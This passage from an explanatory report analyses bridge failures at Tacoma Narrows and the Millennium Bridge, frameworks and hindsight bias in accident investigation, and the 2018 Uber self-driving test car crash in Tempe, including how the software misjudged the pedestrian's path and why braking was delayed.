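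Engineers responded by making suspension bridges heavier and stiffer. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable in wind, although nobody could yet calculate how wind would move a deck.

### A theory for a bridge at rest

The deck of a suspension bridge usually had a *stiffening truss* along each edge, a deep steel framework that kept the roadway from bending under heavy traffic. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan showed that a long, heavy span needs much less of this stiffening, because the deck's weight pulls the cables tight and the tight cables resist bending. Leon Moisseiff, an engineer in New York, translated Melan's *deflection theory* and became a leading designer of the slender bridges it made possible.

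At Tacoma, Clark Eldridge had proposed an $11 million bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. His main span was 2,800 feet long, 350 times the depth of its girders and 72 times its width.

Deflection theory gives where a bridge comes to rest under a load. Engineers who used it treated wind as a steady sideways push, and on that assumption the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could withstand winds of 120 miles an hour. They did not calculate how the deck would move once something disturbed it. That motion depends partly on *damping*, the rate at which a moving structure loses energy, and a calculation of forces at rest does not include damping.

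Moisseiff had also stretched the theory by applying it to a very light span. The cables get their stiffness from the deck's weight, but his main span was about 3.5 times lighter than the Golden Gate Bridge's, according to STRUCTURE. The Tacoma deck had neither a deep truss nor much weight to steady it.

The deck began to ripple during construction, and people called the bridge Galloping Gertie. Observers later recorded waves of 48 inches in a wind of only 3 or 4 miles an hour, though the deck sometimes lay still in a wind of 35. The owners tied the girders down and added stays and hydraulic dampers, with little success. They also hired Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the motion. This differs from the treatment of Challenger's O-rings, because the owners looked for a cure and did not call the motion normal. But they kept the bridge open,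 and STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* says that nobody thought it unsafe.

### How a steady wind twists a deck

On the morning of the collapse, the deck was rising and falling about 37 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock it suddenly began to twist instead, about 12 times a minute, tilting the roadway as much as 45 degrees each way. It broke about an hour later.

Two days after the collapse, the New York Times explained it as *resonance*, and physics textbooks repeated the explanation for decades (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015, *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*). Resonance occurs when an outside force pushes in time with a structure's natural motion, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. A steady wind has no such rhythm, but it can produce one when it flows past a blunt object, because whirls of air called *vortices* break away from the two sides in turn. At 42 miles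 an hour, vortices would have left the Tacoma deck about once a second, too often to match the deck's twisting, which repeated only once every five seconds.

The engineers Billah and Scanlan, in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991), corrected the textbooks. They described the twisting as self-excited, meaning that the deck's own movement created the varying force that kept it moving. Engineers call this *torsional flutter*. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simple version of the mathematics. If θ is the angle of twist, then

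θ″ + (*b* − *a*)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

where θ′ is the speed of twisting and θ″ its rate of change. The term *b* represents the bridge's own damping, ω sets the natural frequency, and *a* represents the wind's effect, which depends on wind speed. The size of the swings changes in proportion to *e* raised to the power (*a* − *b*)*t*/2, where *t* is time. As long as *b* is larger than *a*, a disturbance dies away. Once *a* is larger, the net damping is negative and each swing is bigger than the last. If *a* exceeds *b* by just 0.02 per second, the twist doubles about every 70 seconds.

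The wind separates from the deck at the upwind edge of the girder and forms a vortex. As the deck tilts, the vortices above and below it change the pressure, and at a high enough wind speed they push the deck in the direction it is already turning. The wind thus adds energy to the deck during each swing, and if it adds more than the bridge loses through damping, the twist grows. Unlike resonance, which is strongest at one wind speed, this effect becomes stronger as the wind rises. The physicists Daniel Green and William Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2006), compare it to a flute or a beer bottle, in which a steady breath produces a vibration.

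Nobody has settled what made the Tacoma Narrows Bridge switch from rippling to twisting. The federal investigators blamed a cable clamp that slipped on the north side. Others have proposed that large vertical waves can turn into twisting without such a trigger, and *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) quotes two writers who find no consensus. Flutter can explain why the twisting grew, however it started.

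### What aircraft designers knew

Aircraft engineers had dealt with flutter since the First World War, when wings, tails and bracing wires shook in flight. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, dates the first attempts at a theory to the 1920s and says that engineers had firm equations for the flutter of a thin wing by the mid-to-late 1930s. In 1932, Jacob Den Hartog published a simple test for whether wind would make an ice-coated power line gallop. An engineer could therefore have learned before Tacoma that a steady wind can feed oscillations in wings and other structures.

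Moisseiff could not have used these equations to check whether his deck was safe, because they describe air flowing smoothly around a thin, streamlined shape, and air breaks away from a bridge deck at its edges. The engineer Friedrich Bleich applied the wing theory to Tacoma in the 1940s, but Scanlan says Bleich clearly misapplied it. In 1971, Scanlan and his student John Tomko put models of bridge decks in a wind tunnel and measured how the forces changed as the decks moved. This gave them coefficients called *flutter derivatives* that engineers could use for real bridges.

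Moisseiff could not have used a method published in 1971, but wind tunnels already existed in 1940. Farquharson was testing models of the bridge before it fell, and in early November the owners approved his proposal to fit curved deflectors to the girders. The deflectors might not have worked. The federal investigators found some evidence that streamlining would have made the twisting worse.

### Whether Tacoma's designers could have known

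The suspension bridge designer Othmar Ammann, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman and the engineer Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse for the federal government and reported in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941). In their conclusions, which STRUCTURE reprints, they acknowledged that wind had destroyed lighter and shorter suspension bridges, but wrote that nobody had realized the same forces would affect a bridge as large as this one.

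Four months after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed the earlier failures and wrote that the difficulties were not new and "had simply been forgotten". *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, published by the Washington State Department of Transportation, takes a similar view, reporting that the best designers of the 1930s attributed the old failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The collapse came fifty-one years after the Niagara-Clifton failure, a longer gap than the thirty-year cycle some writers have proposed for bridge disasters.

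The federal investigators of the Tacoma collapse concluded that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that research would make the designs cheaper. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* gives the cause as "Limited knowledge". Knowledge of flutter derivatives was limited, but the designers didn't need them to build a safe bridge. The replacement, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design believe it would still be standing.

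Tacoma Narrows is a fairly clear case of engineers not absorbing existing knowledge. The best defence of Moisseiff is that size had seemed to protect bridges, since great weight does steady a deck and no large modern span had fallen. Ammann wrote that engineers who move into new sizes must rely on judgment and accept failures "as a price for human progress". He had worked closely with Moisseiff, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but he had a point about the limits of theory. That point is less persuasive for a bridge that was much more flexible than any other long span and whose deck had been moving visibly since construction.

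### The Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a 333-metre footbridge across the Thames, designed by the engineering firm Arup with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. Its cables run beside the deck and sag only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre centre span, so it looks much flatter than an ordinary suspension bridge. On opening day up to 100,000 people crossed it, with as many as 2,000 on it at once.

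The deck swayed sideways when the bridge was crowded. The centre span swayed back and forth about once every two seconds, and the south span somewhat faster. The movement died down when people left or stopped walking. Vertical movement stayed within the limits Arup had predicted.

A walker pushes the ground sideways as well as down, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. The sideways push is only about a tenth as strong as the vertical one, and designers had assumed that a crowd's sideways pushes would largely cancel out. That summer Arup had people walk on moving platforms at Imperial College London and the University of Southampton. In July it brought 100 people onto the bridge itself and measured the deck's movement with accelerometers.

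Two of the bridge's engineers reported the results in *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, published in Ingenia. On average, each walker pushed the deck in the direction it was already moving, with a force proportional to the deck's speed. Walkers acted as negative dampers, much as the wind had at Tacoma. A small crowd cancelled part of the bridge's natural damping without visible effect. Above a critical number of walkers, the net damping became negative, and the sway grew until people could no longer walk normally. The critical number was about 160 in tests, but it differs from span to span and depends on the damping.

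### The critical number

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, turned this result into a formula that designers could use. A walker's average sideways force is *F* = *kV*, where *V* is the sideways speed of the deck beneath them. A span moves most in the middle and hardly at all at its ends, so *N* people spread evenly along it have about half the effect they would have if they all stood in the middle. Their combined push is therefore *NkV*/2, with *V* now the speed at midspan. The bridge's own damping resists with a force of 4πζ*fMV*. The two are equal when

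*N* = 8πζ*fM* / *k*

Here *N* is the critical number of walkers. The *damping ratio* ζ is the span's damping divided by the smallest amount that would stop it from oscillating. The frequency *f* is the number of sways per second, and *M* is the *modal mass*, the part of the span's mass that effectively takes part in the sway. Dallard and colleagues put *k* at about 300 newton-seconds per metre, so each walker pushes a deck moving at a tenth of a metre per second with an average force of about 30 newtons.

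The centre span can serve as an example. Ingenia gives its frequency as 0.49 sways per second and its mass as 2 tonnes per metre, or 288 tonnes over the full 144 metres. About half of that, 144,000 kilograms, counts as modal mass. In June 2000 Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) put the measured damping at about 1 percent. The formula then gives

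*N* = 8π × 0.01 × 0.49 × 144,000 / 300 ≈ 59

About 60 people spread along the span would be enough to start the sway. On opening day, the crowd reached 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre at its densest, or more than 700 people on the centre span if its deck is about four metres wide.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the damping a bridge needs. Arup designed for two people per square metre, or about 1,150 on the centre span, which gives a required damping ratio of about 20 percent. Ingenia puts the requirement for this span at just over 20 percent.

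Arup could have stiffened the bridge, but it would have had to roughly triple the centre span's frequency. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the span would have needed at least nine times its stiffness and much more steel. Arup instead fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like car shock absorbers, mostly under the deck. As a precaution, it also added tuned mass dampers, which are weights on springs that reduce vertical movement. The bridge reopened in 2002.

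### Crowds that had done it before

*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) collects about 30 reports of crowds making bridges sway. The table lists six that came before the Millennium Bridge.

| Year | Bridge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Erlach footbridge, Germany | It swayed strongly with 300 to 400 people crossing. |
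| 1975 | Auckland Harbour Bridge, New Zealand | It swayed about 0.7 times a second under a crowd of demonstrators. |
| 1977 | Groves Bridge, Chester, England | It swayed when full of spectators at a rowing regatta. |
| 1990 | Footbridge at the National Exhibition Centre, Birmingham, England | It swayed about 0.7 times a second after major events. |
| 1993 | Toda Park Bridge, Japan | It moved more than a centimetre with up to 2,000 people on it. |
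| 1999 | Solférino footbridge, Paris | Its sway grew exponentially once it had passed a certain strength. |

The Auckland bridge was filmed swaying even though it is a large, conventional road bridge, so the problem did not come from the Millennium Bridge's unusual shape. The Toda Park case was the most useful to a designer because Yozo Fujino and colleagues studied it in detail. They published an analysis of the walkers' movements in 1993, but in *Earthquake Engineering and Structural Dynamics*, a journal that a footbridge designer might have had no reason to read.

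Arup's engineers found several of these cases after the bridge had closed. They wrote that practising bridge engineers did not know about the effect because such cases had not been widely published, and that none of the existing descriptions included measurements of the force. This account is believable, although Arup had an obvious interest in giving it, because the firm also publicized the earlier cases, which weakened its own excuse, and called for designers to check every bridge for the effect.

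### Did the walkers have to fall into step?

Arup attributed the sway to *synchronization*. When enough people happen to step together, the deck moves slightly. Others then find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, which makes the deck move further and draws in more people. Many models of the bridge start from this idea, including the one in *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008).

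Belykh and colleagues argue instead that the bridge starts swaying first, and that people fall into step, if they do at all, because of the swaying. In their example, two walkers mirror each other, one pushing left and the other right with equal force. If the deck moves left while their feet are on it, one walker's leg becomes more slanted and the other's more upright. The more slanted leg pushes harder sideways, so the forces no longer cancel, and the difference pushes the deck further left even though neither walker has changed the timing of their steps.

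Their formula for the critical number, *N* = −*c*₀/σ̄, uses the same reasoning as Dallard and colleagues'. Here *c*₀ is the bridge's own damping, and σ̄ is the average damping each walker adds, which is usually negative. They tested the formula in simulations with three kinds of walker. Walkers in the first model could not adjust their timing, yet the bridge became unstable. Walkers in the third model synchronized readily, but only after the sway had started to grow.

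The evidence from real bridges is more convincing than the simulations. When crowds crossed the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol after a balloon festival, it swayed in two ways at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. The best study of a swaying bridge estimated that only 20 percent of the crowd walked in time with it. Film of the Millennium Bridge's opening shows people's heads and bodies swaying together, but doesn't show that their feet landed together. Even *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), which discusses synchronization as the suspected cause, notes that the walkers there repeatedly fell in and out of step with the deck.

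Arup's own tests also fit this account better than they fit Arup's explanation. People usually take about two steps a second, so they push to each side about once a second. To match the sway of the centre span, they would have had to walk at half their normal pace. But Arup found no lower limit to the frequencies that walkers could excite, and the centre span was among those that swayed most often.

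The newer account also has a gap. Its simulated walkers add energy to the bridge under one plausible balancing rule and remove energy under another. Evidence on which rule people actually follow is limited, so the claim that negative damping without synchronization is "always the trigger" holds for the simulations but is less certain for real crowds. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*, a recent survey, still gives the older explanation that the Millennium Bridge swayed because people locked into step with it.

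The dispute matters to designers because one who believes in synchronization might leave the dampers off a bridge that sways only 0.4 times a second, reasoning that nobody walks that slowly. Belykh and colleagues warn that this would be dangerous.

### Knowing an effect without explaining it

Arup fixed the Millennium Bridge with a formula that doesn't depend on why people push the deck as they do. It had measured the force walkers exert, and that measurement holds whether or not they fall into step. Roebling also stiffened the Brooklyn Bridge without a theory of flutter. An observed effect can therefore count as knowledge if it gives an engineer enough reason to change or test a design, even when nobody agrees on the explanation.

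Engineers have difficulty knowing which other structures an unexplained effect applies to. After Dryburgh, people blamed the stays and went on building flexible decks. Moisseiff's generation thought the old failures concerned small, light bridges. In 1998, a designer who had heard about the demonstrators in Auckland could reasonably have thought the effect was peculiar to that road bridge. Without an explanation that identifies which features matter, it is easy to dismiss an old case because it differs in some way from the new design.

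The Millennium Bridge's designers had a better excuse than Tacoma's. Moisseiff was designing a more flexible version of a kind of structure that had failed before. Arup would have had to connect incidents on a cable-stayed bridge in Japan, a road bridge in New Zealand and a walkway in Birmingham, and nobody had yet published the force law that linked them. Still, Fujino's paper describing a crowd on a footbridge had been in print for seven years, so the Millennium Bridge is also a case of knowledge that existed but was not used. A designer who had read the paper could have asked for a crowd to walk across the bridge before it opened, even without being able to calculate the critical number of pedestrians.

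## How investigators tell missing knowledge from failed process

Investigators seldom say whether an accident came from missing knowledge or a failed process. They state causes and make recommendations, and anyone classifying the accident has to work from those. Five questions help. The set is this report's own, and no investigating body uses it, but each question draws on an existing source.

1. Could theory and tests available beforehand have predicted the failure? This comes from Downer's idea of an epistemic accident.
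2. Had a code, manual or paper already warned of it, and whom had the warning reached? J. K. Finch raised this about Tacoma Narrows when he wrote that engineers had forgotten the earlier failures.
3. Did somebody raise a warning that then got lost? Barry Turner looked for such warnings in every disaster he studied.
4. Would a competent peer organization have failed in the same way? The law of negligence makes this comparison when it measures a professional against reasonably competent members of the same profession.
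5. Do the recommendations ask for research and new tests, or for enforcement and better communication? American law on building investigations lists research separately from changes to codes and practices.

### How precisely somebody has to know

Whether engineers already knew about a failure mechanism depends on how precisely one describes it. Engineers were researching metal fatigue by 1849, as Downer notes, and by the 1870s they had carefully documented how various alloys failed. In 1954, fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners within four months because stress was concentrating at the corners of their square windows. Engineers had known about metal fatigue for a century, but perhaps nobody had known about fatigue at the window corners of a pressurized cabin.

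It is sensible for investigators to judge what was known at the level of detail a designer would have needed to act. For British Airways Flight 38, a designer would have needed to know that ice can come loose all at once, not just that fuel can contain ice. At the Hyatt Regency, a rough estimate of the connection's strength would have been enough.

Downer argues that an ignored doubt doesn't by itself explain an accident, because every complex system goes into service with doubts and disagreements outstanding. Airliners would never fly if engineers had to settle them all first. The argument is a fair objection to inquiries that treat any memo expressing concern as proof of failure. It applies less to a warning that specified the part and how it would fail, especially if nobody seems to have answered it, as with Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's booster joint.

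Comparing an organization with its peers can excuse too much, since a whole trade may be careless. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their owners pointed out that hardly any tug owners supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt an available device. The knowledge may therefore have existed even if competent peers would have done the same.

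### What a mandate lets investigators find

The recommendations are weaker evidence than they look, because investigators can recommend only what their mandate covers. For aircraft accidents, the mandate comes from *Annex 13* (2024), the investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not assigning blame.

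ICAO's definitions of causes and contributing factors do not depend on whether anyone could have known about the hazard. A skipped inspection and an unrecognized property of ice can therefore appear in the same list of causes. The UK's AAIB follows these definitions. Readers can classify the British Airways Flight 38 accident as a case of missing knowledge with some confidence only because the AAIB also said that the industry had not recognized the risk.

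U.S. law requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause, so its members have to decide what goes in the main finding. For Aloha 243, they chose the airline's maintenance and listed omissions by Boeing and the FAA as contributing factors. With the same evidence, a board that did not have to rank factors could have listed all three together.

The international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) wants accident reports to list "contributing factors" instead of "causes". Its position paper, *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), argues that journalists often read only the section on causes, and that the word gives the impression of a few easily avoided errors. It also says that Australia, Brazil and several other countries have dropped "causes" or never used it. Pilots have an interest in this change because they are often blamed for accidents.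 The change might make reports fairer, but it would not remove the influence of hindsight, because once an accident has happened, it is easy to decide what would have prevented it, whichever term the report uses.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which investigated the Hyatt Regency collapse under an earlier name, has powers to investigate building failures that are modelled on the NTSB's. According to NIST's *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?*, a 2002 law directs its teams to establish the "likely technical cause" of a failure and to recommend changes to codes or further research. The teams do not consider fault or negligence. NIST also chooses cases partly by whether an investigation is likely to produce significant new knowledge or recommendations for building codes, so its reports are a poor sample for counting how often buildings fail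 for unknown reasons.

The mandate also limits what NIST can say about the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida, which partly collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST (2026) attributes the building's narrow safety margins mainly to "severe and widespread deviations" from the codes of the day, some limitations in those codes, and construction that departed from the drawings. Most of this suggests a process failure, though the limitations in the codes may reflect a small gap in knowledge. Because NIST does not decide who was culpable, its technical findings largely leave open why the process failed.

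NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026) lists the signs witnesses noticed. About three weeks before the collapse, a planter on the pool deck had cracked, and a nearby gate had jammed because one side had dropped less than half an inch. Two weeks later the gate jammed again, now an inch out of line, and water began running down all four sides of a garage column. On the last day, a leak in the garage ceiling grew from a drip to a stream. NIST's engineers can match these signs to the failure of particular connections, but a resident would have seen a stuck gate and a leak in a garage that had leaked for years.

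### Hindsight

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgment of what led to it. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the event had ended. He told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred, so three of these groups had false information.

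Fischhoff ran this design six times, with four events and 80 to 100 students each time. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who did not know the ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the probability given to a British victory rose from 33.8 percent to 57.2 percent.

This does not prove a bias, because an outcome can be real evidence about how likely it was. The later experiments addressed that problem. In the second, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they had not. Their estimates still rose by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew it guessed an average of 8.7 points higher than classmates who made the same guess without knowing it. An investigator deciding what a manager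 should have foreseen has much the same task.

For accident investigation, the students' ratings of the evidence may matter more than the probabilities. They rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, a memo about a stuck valve looks more important after a stuck valve has led to a reactor meltdown.

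Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them in 2025. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments, and warning people about it has little effect. The size of the bias in professional investigators is less certain, because they spend months rather than half an hour on the evidence but also know the outcome from the first day.

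Hindsight leads investigators to find process failure too often because it makes weak signals look like clear warnings. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) gives the example of a group of Italian scientists and a former official. In 2012, a court convicted them of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people, and sentenced them to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014.

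Investigators can reduce the problem by looking for the same signal where no accident followed, as the AAIB did for British Airways 38 and statisticians did for Challenger. Records written before the accident are better evidence than later testimony, because knowing the outcome also changes what people remember. In a study Fischhoff describes, people estimated the probabilities of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred. Boisjoly's letter of July 1985 is strong evidence because he recorded his fears before the Challenger accident.

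### The defence that nobody could have known

A company at fault benefits when investigators mistake a failed process for missing knowledge. If the failure was unforeseeable, the company was not negligent, and its managers can call for research instead of explaining their decisions. The company often holds the test reports and customer complaints that would show whether the failure was foreseeable.

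Lawyers call this claim the *state of the art defence*. In the European Union, a 1985 directive made manufacturers liable for defective products even without negligence. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, argued that a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about a study by a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal.

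The directive does not cover bridges, but its test fits the Millennium Bridge fairly well. A court using it would probably find that the 1993 paper on swaying crowds was accessible, even though it was published outside the designers' field. Not knowing about published research may explain a designer's mistake, but it would be a weak defence.

American states disagree about the state-of-the-art defence, and some equate the state of the art with industry custom. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), an asbestos case, New Jersey's highest court refused to allow the defence, partly because the state of knowledge depends in part on how much an industry spends on safety research. The court restricted the ruling two years later, but the argument is good. An organization can be ignorant because it chose not to investigate, and Thiokol and NASA were ignorant about cold O-rings partly for this reason.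 That kind of ignorance is a process failure and should not count as a mechanism gap.

### The engineering cases compared

The table applies the five questions to the accidents from the Hyatt Regency to the Millennium Bridge. "Contested" marks an answer that participants or later writers disagree about.

| Accident | Predictable beforehand? | Existing written warning, and its reach | Warning raised and lost? | Would a competent peer have failed? | Main remedies | Class |
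|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt Regency | Yes, with a rough calculation | Steel specification, available to both firms | Yes | Probably not (contested) | Checks and inspections | Process failure |
| Therac-25 | Yes for the unprotected beam, though the bugs were hard to find | Papers on concurrent programs, which may not have reached the maker | Yes | Not in removing the interlocks | Independent hardware protection | Process failure, with some unabsorbed knowledge |
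| Challenger | The danger of cold, but not the odds of failure (contested) | Memos and test results inside NASA and Thiokol | Yes | Unclear (contested) | New joint and changes in management | Process failure |
| British Airways 38 | No | Research on ice in fuel, but not on its sudden release | No | Probably | Research, new tests and a redesigned part | Mechanism gap |
| Aloha 243 | Cracks, but not how they joined up | Boeing's bulletin, which reached the airline | Yes (contested) | Unclear (contested) | Research, and better maintenance and supervision | Mechanism gap (contested) |
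| Tacoma Narrows | Not by calculation, but earlier failures pointed to it (contested) | Reports of 19th-century collapses, which engineers had forgotten or explained away | No, the owners were looking for a cure | Probably (contested) | Stiffer decks and research | Unabsorbed knowledge |
| Millennium Bridge | Yes, with a crowd test | A 1993 paper outside the designers' field | None known | Probably | Dampers, measurements and wider publication | Unabsorbed knowledge |

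An accident's class depends largely on the columns on prediction and written warnings. The other columns help show where an organization went wrong, but a lost warning or an unusually careless firm does not mean the mechanism was known.

In the Hyatt Regency case, the dispute over what other engineers would have done concerns the local custom of leaving connection design to the fabricator, but even under that custom somebody had to do the calculation.

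Whether the Challenger accident came from missing knowledge or failed process depends on which organization one compares with NASA. If Vaughan is right that the managers followed normal rules, another organization with the same rules might well have launched, although NASA had written those rules itself.

Aloha 243 is the hardest accident to classify because the answer depends on whether one asks why the roof came off or why the aircraft was still in service. Comparing Aloha with other airlines does not settle the question. If its maintenance was typical, as the airline said, the NTSB's criticism would also apply to other airlines and to the FAA, which supervised them all.

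## The Uber crash in Tempe and where the search for causes stops

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down.

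When the NTSB published its evidence in November 2019, WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) led with the software's failure. Less than two weeks later, the board named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. Both accounts fit the evidence, and an investigator's choice between them depends on a *causal model*, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter.

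### The last six seconds

The table is based on data from the car, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
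| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along that lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so the software registered an emergency but suppressed braking |
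| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm and the start of a gentle slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, which matched neither assumption.

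The NTSB is less clear about why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It blames the lack of a crosswalk in one passage of its report, but other passages indicate that the software could recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks and did not predict that they would cross. Beyond that, the NTSB says only that identifying objects is a challenge for any such system.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check whether the danger was real, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, so the software sounded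 an alarm and started to slow the car gently.

The delay mattered less than the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path several seconds earlier. The recorded speeds put the car about 73 feet from her when the delay began. At 43 mph, it needed about 68 feet to stop if the brakes worked at full force immediately, but the software could use only about three-quarters of that force and had to build it up gradually. Even without the delay, the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

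The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, by slowing the car enough for her to get past, and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. This result may be a little generous, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was going slightly faster than the system's stated limit of 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the crash at the correct speed with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided it or slowed down considerably.

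The operator's phone had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She looked down at the console where she had put the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

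### Four models of one crash

The oldest of the models treats an accident as a chain of events, each of which causes the next. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues give the Domino Model of 1931 as the classic example in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. In Tempe, Herzberg stepped into the road, the software misjudged her path, the operator was looking down, and the car hit her. Removing any one of the events before the collision would have prevented it, and the operator's lapse is the easiest to single out because she only had to look up. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, similarly listed the darkness and Herzberg's impairment by methamphetamine among the "links in the crash sequence."

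In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson objects that the choice of where to begin a chain of events is subjective, and that such chains leave out systemic factors. A chain that starts with Herzberg's first step includes nobody from Uber except the operator, while one that starts in autumn 2017, when Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, also includes the managers who made that decision.

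The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are errors by front-line workers, such as a driver who looks away. Others are *latent conditions*, weaknesses that designers or managers created long before the accident. Much of the NTSB's analysis follows this model and repeatedly refers to "layers of safety redundancy". Volvo's brakes were one layer, and the second crew member was another. Supervisors could have provided a third by checking video from the camera that faced the driver, but they rarely watched it.

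Reason's model can mislead because it pictures defences as separate slices. If three defences each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. Uber's defences were not independent, because so many of its decisions left the remaining operator to catch whatever went wrong, so the chance that they would all fail was close to the chance that she was looking away. An analyst who uses the model can stop after naming the missing layers, without asking why one company had removed so many of them.

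Jens Rasmussen, a Danish systems researcher, arranged the causes of accidents on six levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to government policy at the top. He argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves work towards the limits of safety, often without anyone choosing to accept more risk. Uber's change from two operators to one fits this pattern. It let the company run more test cars, and it looked reasonable because a new tablet had simplified the second operator's job of recording unusual events.

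Analysts draw Rasmussen's levels in a diagram called an *AcciMap*. Stanton's *Actor Map and AcciMap* used one to move attention from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences on the crash, including state and federal regulation. Arizona required only that somebody be able to direct the car if necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, invited developers to submit safety reports but did not evaluate them. The diagram ends with government, so it has no level for rivalry between states over technology companies, which might explain why Arizona wanted so few rules.

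Stanton and colleagues compared eight investigation methods on the Tempe crash, and AcciMap came out best. But two of their four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, whose work is also the basis of AcciMap, so the comparison favoured it. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its success on one of those sets was unsurprising. They also warn that different analysts may produce different AcciMaps, because the method has no built-in list of factors.

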